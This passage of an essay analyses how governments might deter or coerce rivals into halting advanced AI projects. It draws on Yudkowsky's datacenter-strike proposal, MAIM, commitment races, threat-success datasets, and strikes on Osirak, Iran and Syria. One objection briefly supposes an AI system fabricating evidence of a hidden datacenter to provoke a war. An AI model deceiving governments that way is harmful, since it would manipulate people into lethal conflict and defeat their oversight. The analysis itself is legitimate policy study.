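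A treaty with inspections can supply some of the missing assurance. A government whose datacenters have just passed inspection can show that an attack on them would break the agreement. Inspectors can also reassure it that the countries making the demand have stopped too. Inspections can't make up for the lost chance to catch up, so a country that joins while it is behind may have to accept staying behind in AI.

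### Promising not to use an advantage

A government that intends to keep building could promise not to use its AI against the countries that stop. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might make such a promise believable. They address a scenario in which the United States seems about to gain a lead large enough to threaten another country's survival, which they call trampling, and that country considers starting a war to prevent it. They think such a lead may be impossible, but rivals could fear it anyway.

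The methods that make threats believable work less well for assurances. In the earlier game, a calm declarer would not spend 150 on satellites and aircraft to prevent harm of 120, so spending that much showed that the declarer was frightened. Now suppose the United States would lose 300 in a preventive war. If it intends restraint, it will spend up to 300 to reassure its rival. If it secretly plans to dominate the rival afterwards and expects to gain 1,000 from it, it will spend up to 1,300. The aggressive government would spend any sum that the restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from the spending.

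The penalty for breaking a public promise would have to be larger than the gain, which is 1,000 in this example. American voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if the country benefits. Foreign governments could do little to a country that already dominated them. A president who sincerely promised restraint will also leave office eventually, and his successor may feel differently once domination is within reach.

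Patell and Guest think more highly of arrangements in which the United States would lose something concrete if it attacked someone. For example, it could house many of its AI chips in a country that it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States attacked. It is hard to say how many chips would be enough to deter an attack, because a loss that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that advanced AI had made far richer. The United States might also try to seize the chips, though it would then have to attack the host and the victim at the same time.

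The United States could go further and try to make it impossible to use its AI models to violate other countries' sovereignty. Developers publish documents that set out how their models should behave. They could add respect for sovereignty to these documents and train the models to refuse requests that violate it. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo this training. A rival would also need to know that no secret system lacked these limits. Even a model that refused to design weapons might make discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help to build a successor that didn't refuse.

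Some smaller steps are possible now, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint or giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. The details would matter. For example, a 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as one in which members of the armed forces fight for more than a week, but Patell and Guest point out that an attack with AI-designed weapons might take less time and involve no soldiers.

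They consider each of these steps weak but hope that several together might be enough, because the rival will be uncertain too. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to trample others. Multiplied together, these give an overall chance of 10%. If American promises only halve the last figure, the overall chance falls to 5%, which may be low enough to prevent a war.

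An American promise seems more likely to reassure a rival that is still building AI than to persuade one to stop. Patell and Guest note that a promise may only need to last until the rival catches up. A rival that has halted can't expect to catch up, so it would need a promise that later American governments would keep for as long as the halt lasted.

### Threats that harden resolve

Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2021) argue in *Coercion and Provocation* that threats and attacks often seem to strengthen a rival's will to continue, even though raising the expected loss should weaken it. They call this effect provocation. It is hard to establish from history because governments tend to threaten countries that are already determined. An attack also reveals something about the attacker's character and strength, so the victim may fight harder because of what it has learned rather than because it feels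 insulted.

Dafoe and his co-authors ran survey experiments to separate these explanations. One method was a hypothetical natural experiment, in which chance within the story determines whether the harmful act happens, so readers have no reason to draw other conclusions about the country that did it. Another was a placebo, a comparable story without the feature that should provoke people. They also tested whether changes in other beliefs could explain the result.

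According to research summarized in Peace Science Digest's *Threatened or Actual Harm Can Provoke an Adversary Rather Than Coerce Them*, threats and violence can make people more determined to resist, partly because of concern for reputation and honor. This is more likely when people think their country's honor is at stake. Research in China also found that incidents people there see as provocative, including American naval patrols in the South China Sea, increase public pressure on the government to respond.

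Leaders may be more cautious than these results suggest, because people who answer surveys don't have to fight the wars they recommend. But leaders have to consider public anger even when they don't share it. Suppose that, before any public ultimatum, the first rival in the game expects a response with probability 0.45. This is above its threshold of 0.4, so it stays out. An ultimatum then raises q to 0.6 but makes staying out look like surrender, which the rival's leaders count as a loss of 60. Starting the project would lose them only 50 on average, so they start. The ultimatum makes the response more believable, yet it causes a project that would not otherwise have existed.

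How much face a government loses by complying depends partly on how the declarer makes its demand. A rule that also binds the countries announcing it is less insulting than an order to one country. A government that hasn't started building can comply without anyone noticing, while one that has may need a private warning and a plausible excuse for stopping. Yudkowsky's proposal would therefore cause less loss of face if a rival hasn't yet begun building.

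### How a think tank's report reached Beijing

A country can take offense at words from a rival country even when the rival's government has made no threat. Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS on August 27, 2026, ends with nine recommendations. One is to run an exercise on when and how Washington might act against a Chinese project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes also recommends diplomatic channels with China and argues that building AGI would not automatically let either country dominate the other.

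The recommendation was for an exercise to study whether and when to intervene, but within about two weeks press coverage had turned it into a recommendation to attack. Stokes did discuss military strikes, as the last and most dangerous option, and at an online event on September 3 he said that American agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. The next day, Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, summed up the idea as bombing China's datacenters "to smithereens." TechRadar's headline began "Bomb Chinese data centers." By September 11, WinFuture's German-language *Irrer Vorschlag* ("insane proposal," 2026) had described the proposal as advice that the United States should bomb the datacenters.

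Global Times responded with an editorial that called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism. It noted that Kurt Campbell, a founder of CNAS, had later worked in the White House, and warned that extreme ideas could pass from think tanks into official policy. It also quoted Stokes's remark about working "backwards from the science to the policy implications" and took it as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. In context, Stokes was comparing AGI with nuclear weapons, where an earlier generation had to work out the policy consequences from the physics.

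CNAS states that it takes no institutional positions and that its publications reflect only their authors' views. A Chinese official could accept this and still worry, because people move between CNAS and the government. Global Times also made a more substantial point about assurance. If any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids can count as a strategic threat, no government can be sure which of them it can safely build.

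The editorial is weak evidence of what the Chinese government thinks. Global Times belongs to People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, so it is unlikely to contradict the leadership on a matter like this. But it often takes a harsher and more nationalist tone than Chinese diplomats, and it might have condemned the report even if the leadership wasn't worried. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the report alarmed Chinese leaders. If Global Times would publish such an editorial 90% of the time when they were alarmed and 75% of the time when they weren't, the analyst should raise the estimate only to about 55%.

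The editorial didn't declare a response either. It said "China will not let this fantasy succeed" but didn't name an act that China would punish or say what China would do. The government's own conduct is better evidence of its reaction. That month, Chinese and American officials held talks on AI and discussed a warning channel. The talks don't show that China's leaders were calm, since alarmed leaders might also want to talk, but they do show that the report hadn't stopped them from negotiating.

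Researchers at RAND have already run exercises somewhat like the one Stokes recommends. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which a simulated national security adviser led participants through an AGI crisis. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response. An exercise could therefore help show what American officials would do, but it might also persuade some of them that they had to act. If Beijing heard about the exercise, it could see it as preparation for an attack.

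### Two vows that cannot both succeed

In Yudkowsky's example, Britain, the United States and China are prepared to bomb a Russian datacenter, and Russia vows to answer any such attack with nuclear weapons. This resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window if the other driver sees him do it and can still swerve, but they crash if both throw out their wheels.

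Suppose each side's vow holds with probability 0.8, independently of the other's.

| | Coalition keeps its vow (80%) | Coalition backs down (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia keeps its vow (80%) | Strike and nuclear retaliation: 64% | Project continues: 16% |
| Russia backs down (20%) | Strike without retaliation: 16% | Project continues: 4% |

The two sides collide 64% of the time. If both made their vows more binding, so that each held 95% of the time, they would collide 90% of the time. Making a declaration more credible can therefore be useful when only one side does it but disastrous when both do.

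Russia might make such a vow because it could deter a strike. In the earlier invented example, where a strike carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, a coalition that was sure the strike would succeed would want to strike if it put the risk of extinction above 1.2%. If Russia's vow raises the chance of nuclear war to 80%, that threshold rises to 8.2%. The vow would deter a coalition that put the risk at 5%, but not Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is almost certain.

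The coalition has reason to doubt Russia's vow too. Once the datacenter is destroyed, starting a nuclear war wouldn't save it and would probably destroy Russia. In the terms used earlier, the vow is a threat, while the coalition's declaration is a warning if its fear is real. But a strike on Russian soil would also humiliate Russia, and provocation makes its leaders more likely to retaliate even when doing so is against their interests.

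Two governments can end up deadlocked even when they understand each other. Vincent Crawford showed in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) how negotiators can fail to agree even though both would prefer an agreement. Each decides whether to commit to a demand before knowing how hard it will be to back down. If both commitments hold and the demands are incompatible, they reach no agreement.

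A simplified version shows why they would take this risk. Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 100. If neither is committed, each gets 50. If only one commitment holds, that side gets 100 and the other gets nothing. If both hold, each loses 10. As before, a commitment holds 80% of the time. Against an opponent that doesn't try to commit, a side that tries gets 90 on average instead of 50. Against an opponent that does try, it averages 11.6 by trying and 10 by not trying. So both try, both commitments hold 64% of the time, and each side averages 11.6 instead of the 50 it would get if neither tried.

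If a collision means nuclear war, each side might lose 1,000 instead of 10. If both sides then try to commit, each loses 622 on average, so each would much rather not try when the other is trying. But trying still gains 90 if the opponent hasn't committed yet. A worse war therefore makes each side more careful when the other has already committed, and also gives each a reason to commit first.

### Racing to commit

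In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, argued that agents in a commitment race want to commit as early as possible, and that the results can be disastrous when they commit too soon. He was thinking mainly of advanced AI systems that could modify themselves, but governments have a similar incentive. A government that waits to learn which AI systems are dangerous may find that its rival has already vowed to defend all of them, but if it commits early, it may risk a war over systems that turn out to be harmless.

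Kokotajlo applies the argument to "consequentialists," by which he means agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions, even when someone else's bad behavior created the choice. Such an agent gives way to whoever has committed first, since fighting would only make things worse, so others gain by committing first against it.

Research on provocation suggests that governments usually care how they came to face a choice. A government known to resist bullying, even when resisting does it great harm, is a less attractive target, so its rivals have less reason to race to commit first. But if a rival misjudges that government and commits anyway, conflict becomes more likely.

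Some people working on this problem have suggested a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side could see what the others had announced and withdraw its own vow if the two were incompatible. The delay could start new races, such as a race to decide last. Governments might find it easier to make commitments that are conditional on each other from the start, such as a promise to close large datacenters if the other side closes its own. Two promises of this kind can't conflict, although both sides may do nothing while each waits for the other.

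Yudkowsky advises the allies to speak plainly and well in advance. This helps only if Russia hears them before it makes its own vow, or while it can still abandon it. Russia could also follow his advice and announce that it will treat an attack on any of its datacenters as an act of nuclear war. The allies would then face the choice they had hoped to force on Russia.

### The objection to brinkmanship

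Soon after Yudkowsky's TIME article in 2023, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that threatening to bomb datacenters in nuclear-armed countries would backfire. The critic imagined Xi Jinping declaring AI an imminent threat to human existence and threatening to bomb datacenters in Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantled OpenAI and banned AI research within six months. The critic put the chance that the United States would comply at under 1%.

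In this story, Americans suspect a bluff and expect that giving in would bring more ultimatums, from China and from anyone who saw the first one work. They would more likely speed up AI research, neglect safety and hide their datacenters. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or risk nuclear war, without having made extinction from AI any less likely.

The critic acknowledged that Yudkowsky wanted a treaty among many countries rather than a sudden threat from one. But the critic argued that if a nuclear power refused to join and negotiations failed, the members would be in China's position. One commenter replied that Yudkowsky was only describing how to enforce a treaty. Another answered that most treaties don't rely on armed force, and that members more often enforce them by imposing sanctions or ceasing to comply themselves.

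In his notes from March 2023, Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent for striking a country outside an agreement. He argued that a plan that needed every country to volunteer would be hopeless, since one refusal could doom everyone. He thought a coalition willing to strike and risk retaliation could survive even if Russia stayed out.

This explains why Yudkowsky would accept the danger, but it does not show that Russia would give way. His proposal does answer part of the objection. Xi's imagined ultimatum leaves Americans unsure whether China would stop its own research, whereas a coalition that had already shut down its largest clusters, including military ones, would be asking Russia to accept a rule its own members already followed. Russia would have less reason to suspect a trick or expect endless further demands, and its leaders could comply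 with less humiliation. That seems likely to raise the chance of compliance well above 1%, though nobody has tested it with a nuclear power.

The critic also argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have better options, such as spending vastly more on AI safety and cutting off a defiant country's chips, trade and internet access. Yudkowsky could accept these as earlier steps, but he would still need an answer for a country that already had enough chips and was close to finishing its project, since it might finish before sanctions worked.

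Another objection is that making large datacenters a cause for war would give an AI system that already wanted to destroy humanity an easy way to do so. It could fabricate evidence that Russia was hiding such a datacenter and provoke the coalition into attacking. The critic compared this to the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. Russia could refute the evidence by admitting inspectors, but a government that had just received an ultimatum might refuse on principle, and the coalition could take the refusal as proof.

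The critic accepted that the proposal might make sense to someone who shared Yudkowsky's near-certainty of extinction, but was writing for the many readers who put the risk much lower. Russia's vow would also stop a coalition that agreed with those readers and put the risk at 5%.

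## The record of declared threats

Since the 1980s, political scientists have tried to count how often governments' threats of force against one another succeed. In their main counts, threats made during a crisis succeed between a fifth and three fifths of the time. But these counts include only threats that somebody had tested. Yudkowsky's declaration is supposed to keep anyone from testing it, and threats that succeed in that way rarely get into a dataset.

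### Threats that nobody tests

Successful threats are hard to document. A government that drops a plan out of fear has little reason to announce it, and its archives look much like those of a government that never had a plan. *Dancing in the Dark* (2023), a study by the Dutch think tank HCSS of how people assess deterrence, adds that an adversary may also have lacked the means or resolve to act, or held back for an unrelated reason.

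Political scientists distinguish general deterrence, where a standing threat keeps a rival from starting a dispute, from immediate deterrence, where the rival has already made a move and the defender threatens it directly. Researchers can count only cases of immediate deterrence, because successful general deterrence produces no event. A declaration against AI projects is meant as general deterrence, at least toward governments that have not started building.

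Fearon (2002) argued in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that the crises researchers can count are a misleading guide to the ones that never happened. This selection effect arises because a government's choice of which threats to test depends on how believable each threat is.

Suppose a hundred governments each want a neighbor's island, which a stronger country has promised to defend. Ten are willing to fight for it, and ninety want it only if they can take it without a fight. When a government moves to take an island, the protector sends ships. The ninety then withdraw and the ten invade.

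| | Weak promise | Firm promise |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap-gain governments that make a move | 60 | 2 |
| Determined governments that make a move | 10 | 8 |
| Islands invaded | 10 | 8 |
| Share of crises in which the ships work | 86% | 20% |

The firm promise prevented sixty crises and saved two more islands than the weak one. But a researcher who studied only the crises would conclude that weak promises work four times as well as firm ones.

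Fearon's historical example is Germany's dispute with Venezuela in 1903. Germany had made inquiries in Washington and expected no American resistance when it sent gunboats to collect debts. Theodore Roosevelt then concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration. Fearon doubts that this threat was a very credible sign that Roosevelt would go to war, but it worked because Germany was seeking an easy gain.

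The same filter would apply to a firm declaration against AI projects. In the earlier example of ten rivals, those that valued a project most started despite a credible threat. A coalition that deters nine governments should therefore expect the tenth to be unusually hard to stop with another warning.

### How often threats have worked

Paul Huth and Bruce Russett made the best-known count of deterrent threats in *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984). They examined 54 cases (58 in a later version) between 1900 and 1980 in which one state threatened another and a third state threatened to defend the victim. They included a case only if the challenger's threat and the defender's counterthreat left visible traces, such as public statements or troop movements. The defender's threat counted as a success if the challenger neither attacked nor won substantial concessions under threat of force, so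 the Munich agreement of 1938 is a failure.

Deterrence was more likely to succeed when the defender had close economic and political ties to the threatened state, and when it had a local military advantage. A formal alliance made no systematic difference. This fits the idea that rivals give more weight to a defender's visible stake than to its written promise. That is a difficulty for a coalition whose stake in a foreign datacenter is a fear that others may not share.

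Lebow and Stein (1990) reexamined the cases and rejected most of them because they found no good evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack or that the defender meant to fight. For example, they thought Japan had no immediate plan to invade Mongolia in 1936. They accepted ten cases, of which at most two were successes. In *Testing Deterrence Theory* (1990), Huth and Russett defended their approach and objected that judging intentions without fixed rules lets a researcher's knowledge of the outcome affect the coding.

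Fearon thinks the selection effect explains much of the gap. By keeping only the cases where both sides were serious, Lebow and Stein kept the challengers least likely to back down. He adds that a threat can succeed even when no attack was coming, if it saves the victim from making concessions. Fearon's earlier reanalysis of Huth and Russett's data, in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), also supported his argument.

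*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) is a dataset of 210 compellent threats, in which one or more states demanded that another change the status quo and threatened force if it refused. It excludes threats between countries already at war and demands that a country accept a loss it had already suffered. It includes bluffs and demands that the challenger expected the target to reject, because targets can't always recognize them at the time.

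Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, applied a stricter rule to the same threats, counting a threat as a failure if the challenger had to use any force. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, counted only demands backed by an explicit or tacit threat to use nuclear weapons.

| Source | Threats counted | Rule for success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huth and Russett | 58 deterrent threats on behalf of another state | No attack and no substantial concessions | 59% |
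| Lebow and Stein | 10 deterrent threats they judged serious | The threat persuaded the challenger to hold back | At most 20% |
| Sechser | 210 compellent threats | Target complied in full | 41% |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | The same compellent threats | Full compliance without any force | Just over 30% |
| Downes and Glaser | 10 nuclear compellent threats | Target plausibly gave way to the threat | 30% |

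The gap between 59% and 41% is weak support for Schelling's view that compellence is harder than deterrence, because the two counts use different rules and both leave out threats that worked so well that no crisis followed.

Yudkowsky's order to North Korea to shut down its datacenter is best compared to compellence. Such demands have won full compliance somewhat less than half the time. Military strength doesn't seem to help, since challengers that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 60% for those that spent less. Sechser suspects that targets are more afraid of further demands when the challenger is strong. Weak states may also make threats only when their chances are unusually good.

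Threats accompanied by a show of force, such as mobilizing troops, succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 12.5% for threats without one. Democracies did no better than other states (40% compared with 42%), although their leaders should face larger audience costs. Sechser takes this as a reason to doubt that tying hands works better than sinking costs. But leaders may mobilize mainly when they already expect to win, which could also explain the higher success rate. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford thesis on every compellent threat and mobilization by American presidents since 1970, uses more than 124,000 archival documents to question the standard theories of both kinds of signal.

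Nuclear weapons add little to the success of threats in these data. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded in 20% of cases under Sechser and Fuhrmann's rule, compared with 32% for other challengers. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states make harder demands, and found that 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% of other states' demands. American threats failed to free the crew of the *Pueblo*, a Navy ship that North Korea seized in 1968, or the embassy hostages in Tehran in 1979, although releasing them would have done the captors little material harm.

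Downes and Glaser object that hardly any of these disputes involved a nuclear threat. They count three plausible successes among the ten threats they accept: against Japan in 1945, the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962, and China in its 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union. Three successes in ten cases are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

They also distinguish threats a target expected when it entered a dispute from threats that surprise it. A target that expected the threat has already decided to risk it, while a surprised target has to reconsider. A late declaration about AI therefore has some chance of working, because a government that began its project before anyone threatened datacenters hasn't yet weighed that risk, though by then it also has more to lose by stopping.

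### The wars of 1914, 1939 and 1990

Yudkowsky blames both world wars and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on governments that failed to foresee how others would respond. These examples support his case best if a clearer threat would have changed those governments' decisions.

In July 1914 Austria-Hungary, with German support, sent Serbia an ultimatum after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Fearon compares what the two governments expected from their possible opponents. They were almost certain that Serbia would fight, so its mobilization changed nothing. They thought Russia might well fight. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, told his assistant that a continental war against Russia and France was about as likely as a war confined to Serbia, but he went ahead. When reports of Russian military preparations reached Berlin, he concluded that Russia would probably fight and began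 trying to make Russia look like the aggressor.

Britain fits Yudkowsky's account better. Bethmann thought a world war that included Britain was possible but less likely, and he feared it most. Many historians have argued that an earlier, firmer warning from the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, might have averted the war. When a fairly clear warning reached Berlin on the night of July 29, Bethmann cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint, but Austria-Hungary was by then too committed to turn back quickly.

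German leaders discounted Grey's earlier hints that Britain would fight, and until Britain declared war on August 4, some still thought it might stay out. Fearon thinks they had some reason to discount the hints, since Britain could have gained by hinting that it would fight even if it didn't intend to. Grey's cabinet also had not decided to fight, and many of its members opposed war until the last days. Plainer language couldn't have solved that problem, and a coalition that had not decided whether it would bomb a datacenter would have it too.

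Some British messages in 1939 were blunt, although *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cites the view that Hitler read Britain's messages himself and mistook diplomatic courtesy for weakness. In March Neville Chamberlain told Parliament that Britain would give Poland all the support in its power if Polish independence was threatened. On August 22 he wrote to Hitler that Britain would fight. He mentioned the claim that a clearer British position could have prevented the war of 1914, and said that this time there would be "no such tragic misunderstanding."

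Hitler told his generals the same day that the Western leaders he had seen at Munich were little worms. He was also about to sign a pact with Stalin, which would leave Britain and France with no major ally in the east. The historian Richard Overy thinks Hitler disbelieved a clear threat and expected the war to stay confined to Poland. Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction*, puts more weight on Hitler's belief that Germany's chances would worsen as its opponents rearmed, so on his account Hitler accepted much of the risk. Britain and France did declare war, but Hitler had correctly judged that they could not save Poland.

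Kuwait is the best case for Yudkowsky's view. In July 1990, as Iraqi troops gathered on the border, the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told Saddam Hussein that the United States took no position on his border dispute with Kuwait. She said she hoped he would settle it peacefully, but she didn't say the United States would fight if he invaded. Fearon thinks the war arguably grew out of the lack of a threat, but notes that two other political scientists, Shibley Telhami and Janice Stein, disagree.

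Saddam's later conduct gives some reason to doubt that a clear threat would have kept him out of Kuwait. He refused to withdraw by the UN Security Council's deadline of January 15, 1991, even though a coalition with hundreds of thousands of troops stood ready to enforce it. A threat in July 1990 might still have worked, because staying out of Kuwait would have been much less humiliating than withdrawing. That is a good reason to declare a threat early, but it is separate from the case for making the threat clear.

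### Attacks on nuclear programs

The closest precedents for a threat against AI projects are threats to stop weapons programs by force. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that states are more likely to attack, or consider it, when they fear that the other government would use the bomb or become more aggressive with it. A history of violent conflict between the two states also had a strong effect, and a later reproduction recorded by FORRT got the same estimate from the original data. Their 2009 working paper, an earlier version of the study, found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers.

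If that carries over to AI, a coalition that really feared extinction would probably be willing to strike. But individual decisions look more cautious than the statistics suggest. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear program, but American officials decided against it, partly because of the military cost. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant and called it off at the last minute. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk war over North Korea's program but reached an agreement instead. China, Pakistan and North Korea all later built nuclear weapons.

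Most of these plans were secret, so they can't show whether announcing them would have worked. They do suggest that a rival may reasonably doubt a declared threat to strike, since frightened governments often choose to live with the danger.

The record of declared threats also lacks a good precedent for a strike on a nuclear power. Fuhrmann found that the Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, after China had the bomb, but the only attack on a nuclear-armed state's facility in his survey came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant and came nowhere near it. Downes and Glaser count the 1969 crisis as a success because it ended with China agreeing to talks about the border, though China kept its nuclear weapons.

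### Osirak

Yudkowsky's own precedent is Israel's June 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and international inspectors monitored it. Two days after the raid, the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, a threat the raid had shown it was willing to carry out.

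*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons program, which it had not had before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The program was inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, according to figures from Dan Reiter cited in RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012).

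In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter also doubts that the raid delayed Iraq much, because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. A defender of the raid can reply that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the program in 1991, and that without the raid it might have had a better reactor and foreign help. Forcing Iraq onto a slower route may have mattered a great deal, but it took a much larger war to stop the program that followed.

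Begin's declaration didn't stop Syria from secretly building a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 before it began operating. Other governments may have given up nuclear plans because of the Osirak raid, and outsiders might not know.

*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) identifies conditions that helped past strikes succeed. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their work at one site, and the attacker knew where it was. Iraq also depended on a foreign supplier, France, which refused to help its nuclear program after the raid. A country that buys its AI chips abroad would be similarly vulnerable, because an attack could lead its suppliers to stop selling to it, while a country that makes its own chips could replace what it lost.

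In a 2011 policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggested that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the nuclear program is. A state at an early stage may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A state at an intermediate stage faces higher costs but also has a stronger motive to get a deterrent. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, and an attack may persuade its leaders to build a weapon. If the same pattern holds for AI programs, strikes would work best against countries with few chips and worst against the United States and China, which are each other's targets under MAIM.

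### Iran

American and Israeli leaders said for years that they might use force to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Barack Obama said "all options" were on the table, and Benjamin Netanyahu spoke more openly of attacking. As far as outsiders know, Iran never built a bomb, though it came closer. A 2015 agreement limited its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching to 60%. Weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the work needed to reach that level is done by 60%.

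In March 2025 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a weapon. Trump gave Iran 60 days to reach a new agreement. Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, which Trump described as day 61, and the United States joined nine days later, striking nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

The threat may have deterred Iran from building a bomb for two decades, though Iran may also have had other reasons to stop short. If the threat was meant to keep Iran from getting close to a bomb, it failed. The attackers struck Iran even though American agencies estimated that it had not done what American presidents had most plainly warned against. A government considering an AI project could conclude that staying just within a declared limit offers little protection once a rival becomes frightened enough.

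Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's program, but he and Israel went to war with Iran again in late February 2026. He has long said the purpose was to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. The heaviest fighting wound down in April. According to *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), a mid-November Bloomberg report in The Business Times, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025. It has since lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's rule of thumb if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA can't rule out that Iran has diverted some of it.

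The agency also wants to inspect an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never visited. In *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, Weiss (2026) reports that Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, a day before the first inspection was due. The bombing began the next morning, and the inspectors still don't know exactly where the plant is.

For a while in 2026 it looked as if IAEA inspectors would return to Iran's nuclear sites. The United States and Iran signed an interim memorandum, and the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said in June that inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026). By November inspectors had access only to the Bushehr power plant. Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while the United States publicly threatens its nuclear sites, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind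 Spot Growing Inside Iran*. On November 18, Asharq Al-Awsat quoted an Iranian deputy foreign minister as saying that the agency probably wants to see the damaged sites to judge how well American weapons worked.

That suspicion is a serious problem for MAIM, whose supporters hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Inspectors can reassure a rival, but they can also identify targets for it and, after an attack, report what survived. Carrying out the threat against Iran left the attackers knowing less about its nuclear program than before. They could hardly deter Iran from taking a secret step toward a bomb if they could not detect it.

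### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria is the clearest recent case in which a leader declared a red line, saw it crossed and did not strike. On August 20, 2012, Obama told reporters that it would change his calculations if "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" started moving around or being used in Syria's civil war. By June 2013 his administration had concluded that Bashar al-Assad's forces had used sarin several times on a small scale, and it responded by promising more help to the rebels. On August 21, 2013, a much larger sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, or over 1,400 according to the American government.

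Obama's warning against the use of "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons left Assad room to experiment, because nobody had said how much that was. Small attacks brought no strike. Obama prepared a strike after the Ghouta attack, but the British Parliament voted against taking part, and he then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed likely to refuse.

On September 9 a reporter asked the secretary of state, John Kerry, whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but added that Assad wouldn't do it. Russia, Assad's ally, took up the idea the same day. Within a week Washington and Moscow had agreed on a plan, and by June 2014 Syria had shipped out the last of the roughly 1,300 tons it had declared.

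The threat failed to deter Assad but then partly succeeded as compellence. People who think Obama's hesitation destroyed his credibility have to explain why Assad gave up most of his arsenal weeks later. American warships in the Mediterranean gave him a reason to comply, and the disarmament plan gave him a way to do so without endangering his rule. He may also have given up weapons he no longer needed much in order to avoid even a small risk of attack.

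The removal of Syria's chemical weapons was incomplete. In April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and Trump launched 59 cruise missiles at the air base involved. UN investigators later held Assad's government responsible, which meant it had either kept some sarin or made more. A government that agreed to delete a dangerous AI model could cheat more easily, since a copy fits on a few drives and needs no factory.

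### From weapons programs to AI projects

Partial success was worth having in most of these cases. Removing 1,300 tons of chemicals from Syria left Assad less to use, and the delay in Iraq meant ten more years without an Iraqi bomb. On Yudkowsky's view, one finished superintelligence would kill everyone, so a declaration would need a far better record than any in the datasets. Suppose ten governments are each 95% likely to be deterred, independently of one another. The chance that all ten are deterred is then 0.95^10, or about 60%. The coalition would have to be ready to strike any government that was not deterred, and every strike would have to succeed.

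Iraq is a better precedent for MAIM, whose supporters need sabotage only to delay a rival. But the delay in Iraq lasted years, and a state close to an intelligence recursion might need only months to catch up.

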